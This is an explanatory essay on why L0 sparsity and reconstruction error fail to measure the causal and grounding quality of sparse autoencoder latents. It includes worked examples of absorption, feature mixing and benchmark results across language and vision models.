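# Why Sparsity and L0 Do Not Measure the Causal or Grounding Quality of Sparse Autoencoders

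## What a sparse autoencoder is and why L0 became its usual score

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one as a sum of a few learned directions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's inner parts produce its outputs, train SAEs mostly on language models. They hope that each direction will correspond to something a person can name, such as Arabic script or a legal term. They usually judge an SAE by how accurately it rebuilds the original activity and how many directions it uses on average to do so. The second measure is called L0, and researchers usually treat lower values as better.

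### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers called an activation vector. In some layers, each number is the output of one neuron. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated properties of the text, which makes the model harder to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) reports that one neuron in a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

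The leading hypothesis about the cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features (properties of its input) than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space instead of its own neuron. For example, two neurons can represent three features if the neurons are the axes of a plane and the features are arrows from the origin, 120 degrees apart, with one along the horizontal axis. The horizontal neuron changes with all three features, so it looks polysemantic, but the direction of the activation vector still identifies which feature is present. This works only when features are rare, because if two occur together, their arrows add up to the reverse of the third, which matches neither feature. Spaces with hundreds of dimensions have room for many nearly perpendicular directions, so features interfere less, but they still need to be rare.

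Recovering features from neurons means solving for more unknowns than there are equations. Bricken and colleagues point out that this is possible only because nearly all the unknowns are zero for any given token, which is the sparsity that "sparse autoencoder" refers to.

An alternative to an SAE is a language model whose own neurons fire sparsely. Bricken and colleagues trained such models, to the extreme of a single active neuron at a time, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with a small calculation. In their example, a neuron is either on or off, and there are four equally common features that never occur together, each of which makes a different next token certain. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts that case perfectly and otherwise spreads its guess over three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for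 two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss drops to ln 2, about 0.69, so the model does better when the neuron mixes two meanings. The calculation shows that sparse activity and single-meaning units are separate properties, although it does not carry over directly to SAEs, which train on squared error rather than next-token prediction.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

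An SAE trains on activation vectors that researchers have collected from a finished model. Call one such vector x. The encoder turns x into a code f, and the decoder turns f back into an approximation x̂:

f = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

Here E and D are matrices and b and c vectors, all of them learned, and σ is an activation function that sets most entries of the code to zero. Each entry of f is a latent. (Many papers call it a feature, which blurs the difference between what the SAE has learned and what the model represents.) The columns of D are the latents' directions d₁, d₂ and so on, so the second equation amounts to

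x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

and a latent's value is the amount of its direction that goes into the sum. The code is usually much longer than the activation vector. On their 512 neurons Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents, and they examined most closely one with 4,096.

In the original design σ is the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Training then minimises

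‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which is a constant λ times the L1 norm of the code (the sum of the absolute values of its entries). A larger λ penalizes activity more, so fewer latents fire and the reconstruction gets worse.

SAEs were trained to reduce the sum of their latents' activations, the L1 norm, because the number of active latents has no useful gradient. A tiny change to a weight almost always leaves that number unchanged, so the gradient is zero. The L1 norm does have a gradient, but it penalises the size of a latent as well as its being active. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) discusses the resulting problem as shrinkage. Suppose one latent, with a direction of length one, represents a component of size a. Minimising (a − f)² + λf gives f = a − λ/2, so the activation is too small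 by λ/2 even if the latent is the right one. The L1 norm also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Halving the encoder's outputs and doubling the decoder's directions halves the penalty without changing the reconstruction or the number of active latents. Early SAEs prevented this by fixing the length of every direction at one.

### Measuring the reconstruction

Mean squared error (MSE) is ‖x − x̂‖² averaged over many tokens. Because it depends on the scale of the activations, papers often divide it by the MSE of always guessing the dataset's average activation vector. This ratio is the fraction of variance unexplained, and one minus the ratio is the explained variance. If an SAE has an MSE of 20 and guessing the average gives an MSE of 100, the SAE explains 80 percent of the variance.

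These figures compare vectors and ignore what the model does with them. A further measure puts x̂ in the place of x, lets the remaining layers run, and looks at the model's cross-entropy loss, which is lower the more probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, the most widely used suite of SAE evaluations for language models, define loss recovered as

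(H\* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

where H is the loss of the untouched model, H\* the loss with the reconstruction in place, and H₀ the loss with the activation set to zero. With losses of 3.0, 3.2 and 10.0 the score is 6.8/7.0, or 97 percent. The high figure owes something to the yardstick. Bricken and colleagues, who used a similar ratio, warned that a model with a whole layer knocked out may be an especially bad baseline, so that the percentage overstates how much the SAE has captured. Rajamanoharan and colleagues report the plain increase in loss instead, which in this example is 0.2.

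### L0 by hand

L0 is the average number of latents that are non-zero per token, or per image patch in a vision model. Take an invented SAE with six latents and three tokens:

| Token | Code | Active latents | L1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0, 2.1, 0, 0, 0.4, 0 | 2 | 2.5 |
| red | 1.3, 0, 0, 0.7, 0, 0.2 | 3 | 2.2 |
| pig | 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.0, 0 | 1 | 3.0 |

The L0 of this SAE on this text is (2 + 3 + 1)/3 = 2. The token with the fewest active latents has the highest L1 norm, so the L1 penalty and the L0 count can rank tokens differently.

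Real codes contain very small numbers, so L0 needs a cut-off below which a value counts as zero. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) gives the typical cut-off as an absolute value of 0.00001. It adds a measure that discounts faint activity by counting how many latents, largest first, it takes to reach 75 or 95 percent of a token's total activation. For "the", the largest latent alone accounts for 84 percent, so the 75 percent count is one. Averaged over the three tokens, the 75 percent count is 1.33 and the 95 percent count is 2. An SAE with many barely active latents can therefore look much denser by L0 than by this measure.

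The same table can also be read by column. The fifth latent fires on two of the three tokens, and the third latent never fires. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* warns against confusing this per-latent frequency with the per-token count that people normally mean by sparsity. The frequencies of all the latents add up to L0, but an L0 of 2 can come from all six latents firing on some of the tokens or from two latents firing on every token while the rest are dead.

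### How the architectures set L0

In a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty, the researcher chooses the penalty weight λ and measures the resulting L0 after training. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest entries of each code and zeroes the others, which fixes L0 at k for every token and makes a penalty unnecessary. BatchTopK applies the same rule to a whole batch. From a batch of n tokens it keeps the nk largest entries, so L0 averages k per token, but a complicated token can use more latents than a simple one.

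A JumpReLU SAE gives every latent its own learned threshold. Values below the threshold become zero, and values above it pass through unchanged, which avoids the shrinkage. Rajamanoharan and colleagues train it with a penalty on L0. For a single token, L0 has no useful gradient, because a small change in a threshold usually leaves the count the same. But the expected L0 over many tokens does change, because raising a threshold changes how often the latent exceeds it. They estimate the gradient of this expected value from the values in a narrow window around the threshold.

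Matryoshka SAEs nest several dictionaries inside one another. Each dictionary, from the smallest to the full width, must reconstruct the activation on its own. This favours general latents in the smaller dictionaries and specific ones among the latents added later. The nesting affects what the latents learn more than how many of them fire, and the version in SAEBench uses BatchTopK's sparsity rule.

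In most of these designs, the developer can choose L0. TopK and BatchTopK set it directly, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe a variant of the JumpReLU penalty that steers training towards a chosen target. An evaluator can also change L0 after training. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) applies a TopK step at evaluation time to every SAE it tests, without assuming that the SAE was built for one.

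### From training aid to score

Researchers can choose L0 in advance, so a low L0 is not an achievement by itself. They instead compare architectures by their reconstruction error at the same L0, and the plot of this comparison, the sparsity-fidelity curve, became standard in the field.

The curve started as a working tool. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues wanted a single number to track progress, like the test loss in ordinary machine learning. They first tried the total information needed to describe the code and the data, which the best SAE would minimise. They dropped this measure because it did not generally agree with their own sense of which latents were interpretable. Runs with an L0 in the hundreds and a low error could score better than sparser runs. They ended up relying on reading latents by hand, how often latents fired, reconstruction loss, and toy models whose true features they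 knew. Because reading latents by hand was slow, they also plotted L0 against the model's loss with the SAE's reconstruction substituted for the original activations when they tuned training settings. They called these quantities proxies and wrote that they had yet to find a satisfactory metric.

A year later, this plot was the main result of *Jumping Ahead*, for which Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained SAEs of about 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model. They compared three architectures: JumpReLU, TopK and Gated (an older relative of JumpReLU). For each one they varied the sparsity setting and plotted the increase in the model's loss against mean L0. JumpReLU matched or beat the other two at any given L0. They then checked that this gain had not made the latents less interpretable. Five human raters gave 405 judgements, five for each of 81 SAEs, and rated the three architectures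 about equally. *Jumping Ahead* describes principled evaluation of SAEs as a science in its infancy, and leaves open how well its interpretability scores relate to what makes an SAE useful. In 2025 Karvonen and colleagues wrote that the trade-off between sparsity and loss had dominated SAE development, with interpretability results often inconclusive or secondary. They consider a good curve necessary but not sufficient.

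Nobody has a list of the features that a language model really contains. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) explains that no one can therefore check directly how well an SAE has learned them, so the field relies on proxy metrics, which are easy to obtain and which researchers assume track the quality of interest. L0 has kept its place because it is about the easiest of these to obtain. A program counts the non-zero entries of a code that the encoder has already computed, without needing labelled concepts, human raters or a second language model to describe the latents.

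L0 is close to what training already minimises, which gave it some theoretical credibility. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023) cites earlier experiments and proofs in which reconstruction under an L1 penalty recovers the features that generated the data. This is probably the best argument for using sparsity as a guide, but it applies only if the data are sparse sums of fixed directions, and for language model activations that is the hypothesis under study. Because L0 is so close to the training objective, it also has little power to expose faults in that objective. One known fault is absorption, in which a general latent fails to fire on some cases of its concept because a more specific latent fires on them instead. Absorption lowers L0, so it counts as an improvement when L0 is read in the usual way.

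Most papers study SAEs with an L0 between about 20 and 200, and Karvonen and colleagues credit earlier work, including *Towards Monosemanticity* and *Jumping Ahead*, with finding the most interpretable latents in that range. The evidence for this looks weaker than the common use of the range suggests. In *Jumping Ahead*, raters saw SAEs with an L0 near 20, 75 and 150, but the study compares architectures, not levels of L0. It also observes that latents which fire on more than a tenth of all tokens tend to be less interpretable, and that their interpretability improves in sparser SAEs. More recently, *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) found that automated interpretability, in which one language model describes a latent and another predicts from the description when it will fire, scores highest for compact codes. Low L0 and interpretable latents do go together to some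 extent, but whether that makes L0 a measure of quality depends on what quality means.

### Causal and grounding quality

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues gave three criteria for a useful decomposition: a person can interpret when each latent is active, a person can interpret how changing it affects later parts of the model, and the latents together account for a good part of what the layer does. Loss recovered helps assess the third criterion, and researchers have used L0 as a proxy for the other two.

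Grounding quality is how well a latent's activity matches something identified independently of the SAE: a labelled concept, an image region, or a known generating feature in synthetic data. Bricken and colleagues found a latent that seemed to respond to Arabic script, which is easy to check because the script can be identified from its characters. Arabic script makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the latent fires. That share is 25 percent where the latent is barely active and 98 percent where it is strongly active. The latent also fails to fire on some instances of the Arabic prefix "al-", where a different latent fires instead.

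Causal quality is the extent to which changing a latent changes the model's output as intended without affecting the rest of the output. Bricken and colleagues ablated the same latent by setting it to zero and running the rest of the model. In their example, predictions of all the Arabic-script tokens got worse, while the prediction of a full stop improved. They also held the latent at its highest observed value while the model continued a list of the numbers from one to ten, and reported an effect consistent with the Arabic-script interpretation.

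The ablation provides evidence of the latent's effect on the model's output, which the 81 percent figure could not. An SAE of this kind is trained only on activations, not on the model's outputs, so a latent might follow a pattern in the text perfectly without affecting what the model does, or might strongly affect the output while firing on unrelated pieces of text. L0 doesn't measure either property, so a latent that fired on an equally large random set of tokens, with no effect on any prediction, would add the same amount to the count.

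L0 could still be a useful substitute for measures of causal and grounding quality if SAEs with a lower L0 generally scored better on those measures. Researchers usually express such relationships as a rank correlation. The common version, Spearman's, ranks the SAEs from lowest to highest on each of two metrics and compares the rankings. It is +1 when the rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when neither metric tends to rise or fall with the other. If low L0 meant high quality, the correlation between L0 and a quality score would be close to −1.

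## Why equal sparsity and equal reconstruction can hide different content

Two SAEs can have the same L0 and reconstruction error but keep different information about the activations. Reconstruction error measures the size of the loss but not its directions, and L0 only counts active latents. A later layer of the model, or a researcher, may therefore be able to read different information from each reconstruction.

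### Two codes with the same score

In *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, Deshpande (2026) uses a two-dimensional construction to prove that codes with equal sparsity and equal reconstruction error can hold different content. A version of this construction has two inputs, with activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an identity decoder, so each latent supplies one coordinate of the reconstruction. Code A halves the first coordinate and code B halves the second.

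| | First input | Second input | L0 | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | | |
| Code A | (0.5, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.25 |
| Code B | (1, 0) | (0, 0.5) | 1 | 0.25 |

A linear readout predicts some quantity from a weighted sum of the coordinates. Deshpande considers readouts that someone fits separately to the original activations and to the reconstruction, using ridge regression, which minimises the average squared prediction error plus λ times the squared length of the weight vector. If the n rows of a matrix X are activations, the fitted predictions for a target y are K_X y, where

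K_X = X(XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀ

The distortion of y is the squared distance between the predictions from the original activations and those from the reconstruction. In the example, K_X is diagonal, and a coordinate of size t gives a diagonal entry of t²/(t² + 2λ). With λ = 0.5, the entry is 0.5 for a coordinate of 1 and 0.2 for a coordinate of 0.5. If the target is 1 for the first input and 0 for the second, the readout predicts 0.5 for the first input from the original activations and from code B, but only 0.2 from code A. The distortion is therefore 0.3² = 0.09 under code A and zero under code B. If the target is instead 0 for the first input and 1 for the second, the two distortions swap.

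Such a pair exists for every λ above zero (Proposition 1). The two codes have the same decoder, L0, squared error and distortion summed over both coordinates, but each is better than the other for some target.

The gap depends on the penalty λ. As λ approaches zero, a refitted readout can make up for a halved coordinate by doubling its weight, and the gap between the codes disappears. The later layers of a language model cannot do this because their weights are fixed. A layer that reads the first coordinate gets half the usual signal from code A and the full signal from code B, whatever λ is. The proposition covers only refitted readouts.

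### Trained SAEs with matching scores

Deshpande also trained three pairs of SAEs on GPT-2 small. The SAEs in each pair had the same starting weights and training data, but the second was trained to reduce readout distortion as well as squared error. All six SAEs had an L0 close to 31, and their errors differed by at most 0.31 percent, so a sparsity-fidelity curve would hardly separate them. On held-out text, the second SAE in each pair had 10.6 to 11.4 percent less readout distortion than the first.

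That did not make it better in every respect. With its reconstruction in place, the model's predictions on ordinary text stayed slightly closer to the original. But when the model had to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names, its accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower than with the ordinary SAE. In a similar pair of SAEs for Pythia-160M, another small model, classifiers that used five latents were slightly worse at recognising labelled concepts. These effects are small and come from one layer of GPT-2 and a single Pythia pair, but they suggest that when two SAEs have matching scores, one can still be better in some ways and worse in others.

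Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found a much larger difference between SAEs with nearly equal scores. In many language models a few activation coordinates take enormous values, so most of the variance lies along one direction, called the first principal component. An SAE can reconstruct that direction in many ways. For example, if the direction is (1, 0), a single latent pointing along it with an activation of 1 can reconstruct it. Two latents with the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) and activations of 0.625 also add up to (1, 0), because their vertical parts cancel. Training does not favor the first solution when a TopK SAE may use 64 latents per token, and SAEs that start from different random weights learn different sets of latents for this direction.

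These latents are also the ones whose ablation does the most harm. Delisle and Tan ranked the latents of GPT-2 SAEs by how much ablating each one raised the model's loss. On average, only 6.4 percent of the top 50 had a close match in an SAE from another training run. They then added an L1 penalty, which is 1.25 for the two-latent solution and 1 for the single latent. The share with a match rose to 94.9 percent, while L0 fell only from 64.00 to 63.47 and the unexplained variance outside the dominant direction only from 13.94 to 13.87 percent. A latent that recurs across runs can still be incorrect. Even with the penalty, 73 percent of the top 50 pointed only partly along the dominant direction.

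The same direction can make the reconstruction error misleading. Delisle and Tan report SAEs for the model Qwen-2.5-7B that explain 99.96 percent of the total variance but miss 33 percent of the variance outside the first principal component. That component holds about 99.9 percent of the total and the SAEs reconstruct it almost perfectly, so missing a third of the rest adds only about 0.04 percent to the overall error. Qwen is an extreme case. For Gemma Scope 2, a published set of SAEs, the error outside the first component is only about twice the overall error.

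Reconstruction error can also level off long before the latents stop changing. In a small model trained on modular arithmetic, *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* found that reconstruction loss levelled off by the 20th pass through the data, while the latents of separate runs kept becoming more similar for over 1,000 passes.

### A latent for every input

Karvonen and colleagues describe a limiting case in which an SAE scores perfectly on sparsity and reconstruction but is useless. An SAE with unlimited width could have one latent for every activation vector that ever occurs, with that vector as the latent's direction. Each token would then activate one latent, for an L0 of 1 and an error of zero. But the SAE would be a lookup table, with a separate latent for "red" in each sentence and none for what those occurrences have in common.

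Nobody can train such an SAE, but k-means clustering is similar but finite. The algorithm sorts activations into a fixed number of clusters and replaces each with the centre of its cluster, so L0 is always 1. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) compared 16,384 clusters with SAEs of 16,384 latents on DINOv3, a vision model trained on unlabelled images. They also included principal component analysis (PCA), which describes activations by the directions in which they vary most. They fitted every method without labels, then checked the results on ADE20K, a collection of photographs in which people have marked objects and surfaces of 151 classes.

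Coverage in the table is the share of classes for which a single latent or cluster reaches an average precision of at least 0.3. Average precision runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a latent ranks image patches of a class above all other patches. Purity is the share of a latent's 16 strongest patches that have the same label. The error is the fraction of variance unexplained on the training collection's validation images.

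| Method | Error | L0 | Coverage | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 0.508 | 1 | 0.026 | 0.795 |
| PCA | 0.288 | 256 | 0.079 | 0.612 |
| ReLU SAE | 0.166 | 379 | 0.264 | 0.748 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 0.591 | 6.5 | 0.405 | 0.808 |
| Matryoshka SAE with TopK | 0.207 | 64 | 0.576 | 0.788 |

Beattie and colleagues call k-means competitive on reconstruction and sparsity, because the ReLU SAE has a third of k-means' error but needs 379 times as many active units. K-means covers about 4 of the 151 concept classes, while the SAE covers about 40. The k-means cluster that best matched "person" responded to roads.

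Since those two methods sit at opposite ends of the curve, comparing them doesn't show what happens at matched scores. The Matryoshka SAE is a better example. Its error and L0 are both higher than those of k-means, so it does worse on both axes of the sparsity-fidelity curve, yet it covers about 61 classes. Its purity is only slightly higher than that of k-means, which in turn has higher purity than the ReLU SAE. A likely explanation is that k-means divides a class among many small clusters, each fairly consistent but covering only a small part of it, which lowers coverage without lowering purity.

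### SAEs on a network that has learned nothing

A low error is also weak evidence that the network under study contains anything worth finding. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) trained Matryoshka SAEs on the outputs of three networks for 909,873 images from CT and MRI scans. Two of the networks were DINOv3 and BiomedParse, which was trained on biomedical images. The third had BiomedParse's architecture but random weights, so it had learned nothing.

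They trained 32 SAEs per network, with different widths and sparsity settings, and measured explained variance (R²). They also tested how well classifiers could recognise anatomy from the sparse codes, using AUC as the score. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Network | R² of the SAEs | AUC from the full output | AUC from the sparse codes |
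|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedParse | 0.890–0.941 | 0.907 | 0.818 at best |
| DINOv3 | 0.649–0.841 | 0.912 | 0.848 at best |
| Random weights | 0.587–0.915 | not reported | 0.606–0.651 |

(The best values for the trained networks follow from the reported shares, 90.2 and 93.0 percent of the AUC from the full output.)

The best reconstruction of the random network has a higher R² than any reconstruction of DINOv3, although the random network's codes are far less useful for recognising anatomy. DINOv3 also has a lower R² than BiomedParse but a slightly higher AUC. Someone who chose between these SAEs by R² would often pick the wrong one.

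The random network's low AUC is not necessarily the SAEs' fault. Wesp and colleagues don't report what a classifier can do with that network's full output, so the codes may have kept most of the little that was there. The experiment therefore shows that a high R² is possible where there is hardly any anatomical information to preserve. It does not show that the SAEs discarded such information. (SAEs with frozen random parts of their own are a separate problem, because the randomness is then in the SAE and not in the network it describes.)

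Trained SAEs can also have similar L0 and reconstruction error but different average precision. Beattie and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs on different versions and layers of DINOv3. One, trained on a middle layer of a large version, had an error of 0.336 at an L0 of 92 and an average precision over all classes of 0.117. Another, trained on the last layer of a smaller version, had an error of 0.359 at an L0 of 90 and an average precision of 0.312. Much of the difference in average precision probably comes from what those layers represent.

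### Errors of the same size

In 2024, interpretability researcher Wes Gurnee introduced a test of whether SAE errors do more damage than their size suggests. Using SAEs for GPT-2 small, he replaced the original activation with either the SAE's reconstruction or a random point at the same distance from the original, so both substitutes had the same squared error. He then measured how far each one moved the model's next-token probabilities, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The SAE's reconstruction moved them much more, and he called SAE errors pathological.

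Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the test and got the same result, but then changed the comparison. Gurnee's random points lay in any direction with equal probability, whereas real activations vary much more along some directions than others. A random step therefore mostly follows directions in which activations vary little, and GPT-2 is less sensitive to such steps. Lee and Heimersheim instead took steps along the difference between two real activations, or between two random vectors with the same covariance as real activations. This closed most of the gap between the effects of random steps and SAE errors. At layer 6 the effects were nearly the same, although the match varied considerably between layers.

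So the test no longer gives a strong reason to think that SAE errors are unusually harmful. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) supports the view that they are not. Moving an activation towards another real activation had almost the same effect on the model as moving it towards the SAE's reconstruction of that activation, apart from a small, consistent shift. But squared error, which depends only on an error's length, still cannot determine the error's effect on the output. Lee and Heimersheim's two kinds of random step involve no SAE and have equal length, yet their effects differ.

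*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* found that a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of an SAE's error vector and over 90 percent of the vector's norm. The errors are therefore not random noise, and an SAE tends to miss the same kinds of content repeatedly. The average error cannot show this pattern.

### What the two numbers still tell

Reconstruction error limits how much a refitted readout can lose. Deshpande proves that the distortion is at most the squared error times a factor that depends on λ and on the size of the activations and reconstructions. This bound is loose in the two-dimensional example, where it is 1 and the actual distortion is 0.09, but it shrinks to zero as the error does. A large error does not imply a large distortion, because rotating all the activations together would produce a large error but leave every refitted readout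 intact. The rotation would also disrupt the model's later layers, which is why Deshpande kept squared error in the training loss.

Lee and Heimersheim found that pushing GPT-2's activations along the direction of a single latent changed the model's predictions more when the latent came from an SAE with a lower L0. This held for all three types of SAE they tried. A larger change is not necessarily the intended one, so the result is a reason to record L0 when comparing causal scores, but not to use it in their place.

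## How pressure for sparsity produces wrong latents

An SAE can lower its L0, or lower its reconstruction error at a fixed L0, by learning latents that match the model's features less well. In absorption, a general latent doesn't fire on some inputs that contain its feature, which lowers L0. In mixing, one latent's direction combines features that often occur together, which lowers the error.

### Absorption by hand

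Suppose the concept "animal" is present on 20 percent of tokens and the concept "dog" on 5 percent. Every dog is an animal, so the child concept "dog" implies the parent concept "animal". The model represents each concept with its own unit-length direction and adds both directions when a token is about a dog.

A faithful SAE has one latent for the parent direction (animal) and one for the child direction (dog), and both fire on a dog. But the child latent's direction could instead be the sum of the two directions. The child latent could then reconstruct a dog by itself, and the parent latent would only need to fire for other animals.

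| | Faithful latents | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Parent latent fires on | 20% of tokens | 15% of tokens |
| Child latent fires on | 5% of tokens | 5% of tokens |
| Contribution to L0 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Squared error | 0 | 0 |
| Parent cases that the parent latent misses | none | a quarter |

Absorption reduces this contribution to L0 by a fifth without changing the reconstruction, so the SAE looks better on a sparsity-fidelity curve. But anyone who uses the parent latent to find text about animals will miss all the text about dogs.

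An L1 penalty favours the same solution. If each faithful latent fires at a strength of 1, the average L1 norm is also 0.25. The combined direction has length √2, so rescaling it to length one makes its latent fire at about 1.41 on 5 percent of tokens. The average L1 norm then falls to 0.15 + 0.07 = 0.22. In a TopK SAE, absorption frees one of the k places on every dog token, which another latent can fill to reduce the reconstruction error.

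The reconstruction stays perfect only if the strengths of "animal" and "dog" are always in the same proportion. If they varied independently, one direction could not match both, and absorption would add some error.

### Measuring absorption with first letters

Measuring absorption requires a concept with known labels, so *A is for Absorption* (2024) uses the first letter of a word. It compares linear probes (simple classifiers trained on a model's activations) with latents from Gemma Scope, a published set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. It scores both by F1, which combines precision (the share of a latent's firings that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases on which it fires). The latents' precision and recall varied widely, and no SAE matched the probes.

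In a case study, the latent for a first letter failed to fire on a word that begins with that letter. A different latent carried the information and causally affected the model's answer. Absorption can therefore mislead causal tests as well as tests against labels. Ablating the first-letter latent on such a word changes nothing because that latent is already zero, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that the model isn't using the letter.

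*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes how the benchmark turns this failure into a score. The model receives a word followed by the phrase "has the first letter:", after up to ten solved examples. The calculation then has three steps:

1. A linear probe finds the direction p in activation space that indicates a given letter.
2. Classifiers that may use only a few latents, from one to ten, identify the letter's main latents.
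3. For each word, the benchmark multiplies each latent's activation by the part of its direction that lies along p. This gives the latent's contribution to the letter, which the benchmark compares with the projection of the whole activation onto p.

Absorption is present when the main latents supply less than the whole projection and other latents supply some of the rest. For example, if the projection is 10, the main latents might supply 7 and a latent for the word itself 3. The fractional score counts this as partial absorption. Full absorption requires every main latent to be below 0.00000001 and the largest contributor to supply at least 40 percent of the projection. That contributor must also have a cosine similarity of at least 0.025. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two directions that coincide and 0 for two that are perpendicular, so this is a low bar.)

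Using several main latents accounts for splitting, in which an SAE divides one concept among several latents. If one latent covers some words that begin with S and another covers the rest, the words each latent misses need no further explanation. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes the usual rule, which counts an extra latent as a sign of splitting if it raises F1 by more than 0.03.

*A is for Absorption* found that tuning an SAE's settings reduced absorption but did not eliminate it. The cleanest first-letter latents came from SAEs with an L0 of about 25 to 50 in one comparison and 50 to 100 in another. Absorption scores also depend on the architecture, and the metric has reliability problems.

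### Mixing when too few latents may fire

Absorption requires one concept to imply another, whereas mixing only requires two features to be positively or negatively correlated, which is much more common.

Suppose f₁ and f₂ are perpendicular features of length one. f₁ occurs alone on 20 percent of tokens, f₂ alone on 10 percent, both on 30 percent, and neither on 40 percent. The SAE has two latents but may use only one per token. It could learn the true dictionary, f₁ and f₂, or a mixed dictionary of f₁ and (f₁ + f₂)/√2, the sum rescaled to length one.

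| Features present | Share of tokens | Squared error, true dictionary | Squared error, mixed dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ alone | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| f₂ alone | 10% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both | 30% | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| Expected error | | 0.30 | 0.05 |

When both features are present, the true dictionary can reconstruct only one of them. The missing feature has length one, so the squared error is 1, and these tokens add 0.3 × 1 = 0.30 to the expected squared error. The mixed dictionary reconstructs these tokens perfectly and makes errors only on tokens with f₂ alone. Its best reconstruction of those is ½f₁ + ½f₂, which is off by ½ in each direction. The squared error is therefore ¼ + ¼ = 0.5, which adds 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 to the expected squared error.

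Both SAEs have one active latent on 60 percent of tokens, so both have an L0 of 0.6. The mixed dictionary looks far better on the sparsity-fidelity curve, although it has no latent for f₂ and its latent for f₁ does not fire on 60 percent of the tokens that contain f₁. If both latents could fire at once, the true dictionary would have no error. The mixed one would still have an error of 0.05, because it would need a negative activation to represent f₂ alone.

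*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) proves a general version of this result. For two perpendicular features and an SAE that may use one latent per token, the dictionary with the lowest expected error mixes the features. A second theorem shows that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error. Some small change towards mixing always reduces the error, so training moves away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there.

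A shortage of latents has a similar effect, which *Feature Hedging* (2025) studies. Suppose f₂ is present on 20 percent of the tokens that contain f₁, and the SAE is too narrow to have a separate latent for f₂. If the latent for f₁ fires at a strength of 1 whenever f₁ is present, a direction of f₁ alone gives an average squared error of 0.20 on those tokens. A direction of f₁ + 0.2f₂ reduces the error to 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. The narrow SAE therefore has lower error when its latent for f₁ includes a little of f₂.

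Stronger pressure for sparsity can sometimes prevent an SAE from mixing correlated features. In one experiment, f₂ also occurred on 10 percent of the tokens without f₁. The SAE mixed the features with an L1 weight of 0.001, but learned f₁ correctly with a weight of 0.1. A mixed latent also responds to f₂ alone, which raises L0 slightly, and at the higher weight the added penalty outweighed the benefit of mixing. An SAE with enough latents learned both features despite the correlation. So when latents are scarce, a stronger L1 penalty can make them more accurate, even though a tight limit on how many may fire has the opposite effect.

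### Toy models with known features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso first tested SAEs on synthetic activations, whose true features they knew. They generated perpendicular features that fire with chosen probabilities and correlations, added up the active ones, and trained SAEs on 15 million of these sums. They call the average number of active features per sum the true L0. Most were BatchTopK SAEs, which allow a fractional L0.

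Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's smallest model has five features, each present on 40 percent of inputs, for a true L0 of 2. The first feature has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the others, which are uncorrelated with one another. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. Another SAE started from the correct dictionary but had an L0 of 1.8. During training, its latents for the other four features each acquired a positive component of the first. This component was negative when the correlations were negative, and absent when there was no correlation. Below an L0 of 1.7, the latents hardly resembled the true features.

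The negative components are a particular concern for language models, because most topics rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso imagine a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of Harry Potter. They suspect, but did not test, that such mixtures help explain why changing a single latent often has disappointing effects on a model's output, since the change would alter several features at once in combinations that never occur naturally.

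A larger model has 50 features with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. SAEs with an L0 of 11 again learned every feature. At an L0 of 5, every latent was wrong to some extent, and the latents for the most frequent features were the worst. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then built an SAE by hand from the true features and restricted it to an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE. The trained SAE generally had the lower error at L0 values below 11, so a researcher who compared the two by plotting reconstruction error against L0 would reject the correct dictionary.

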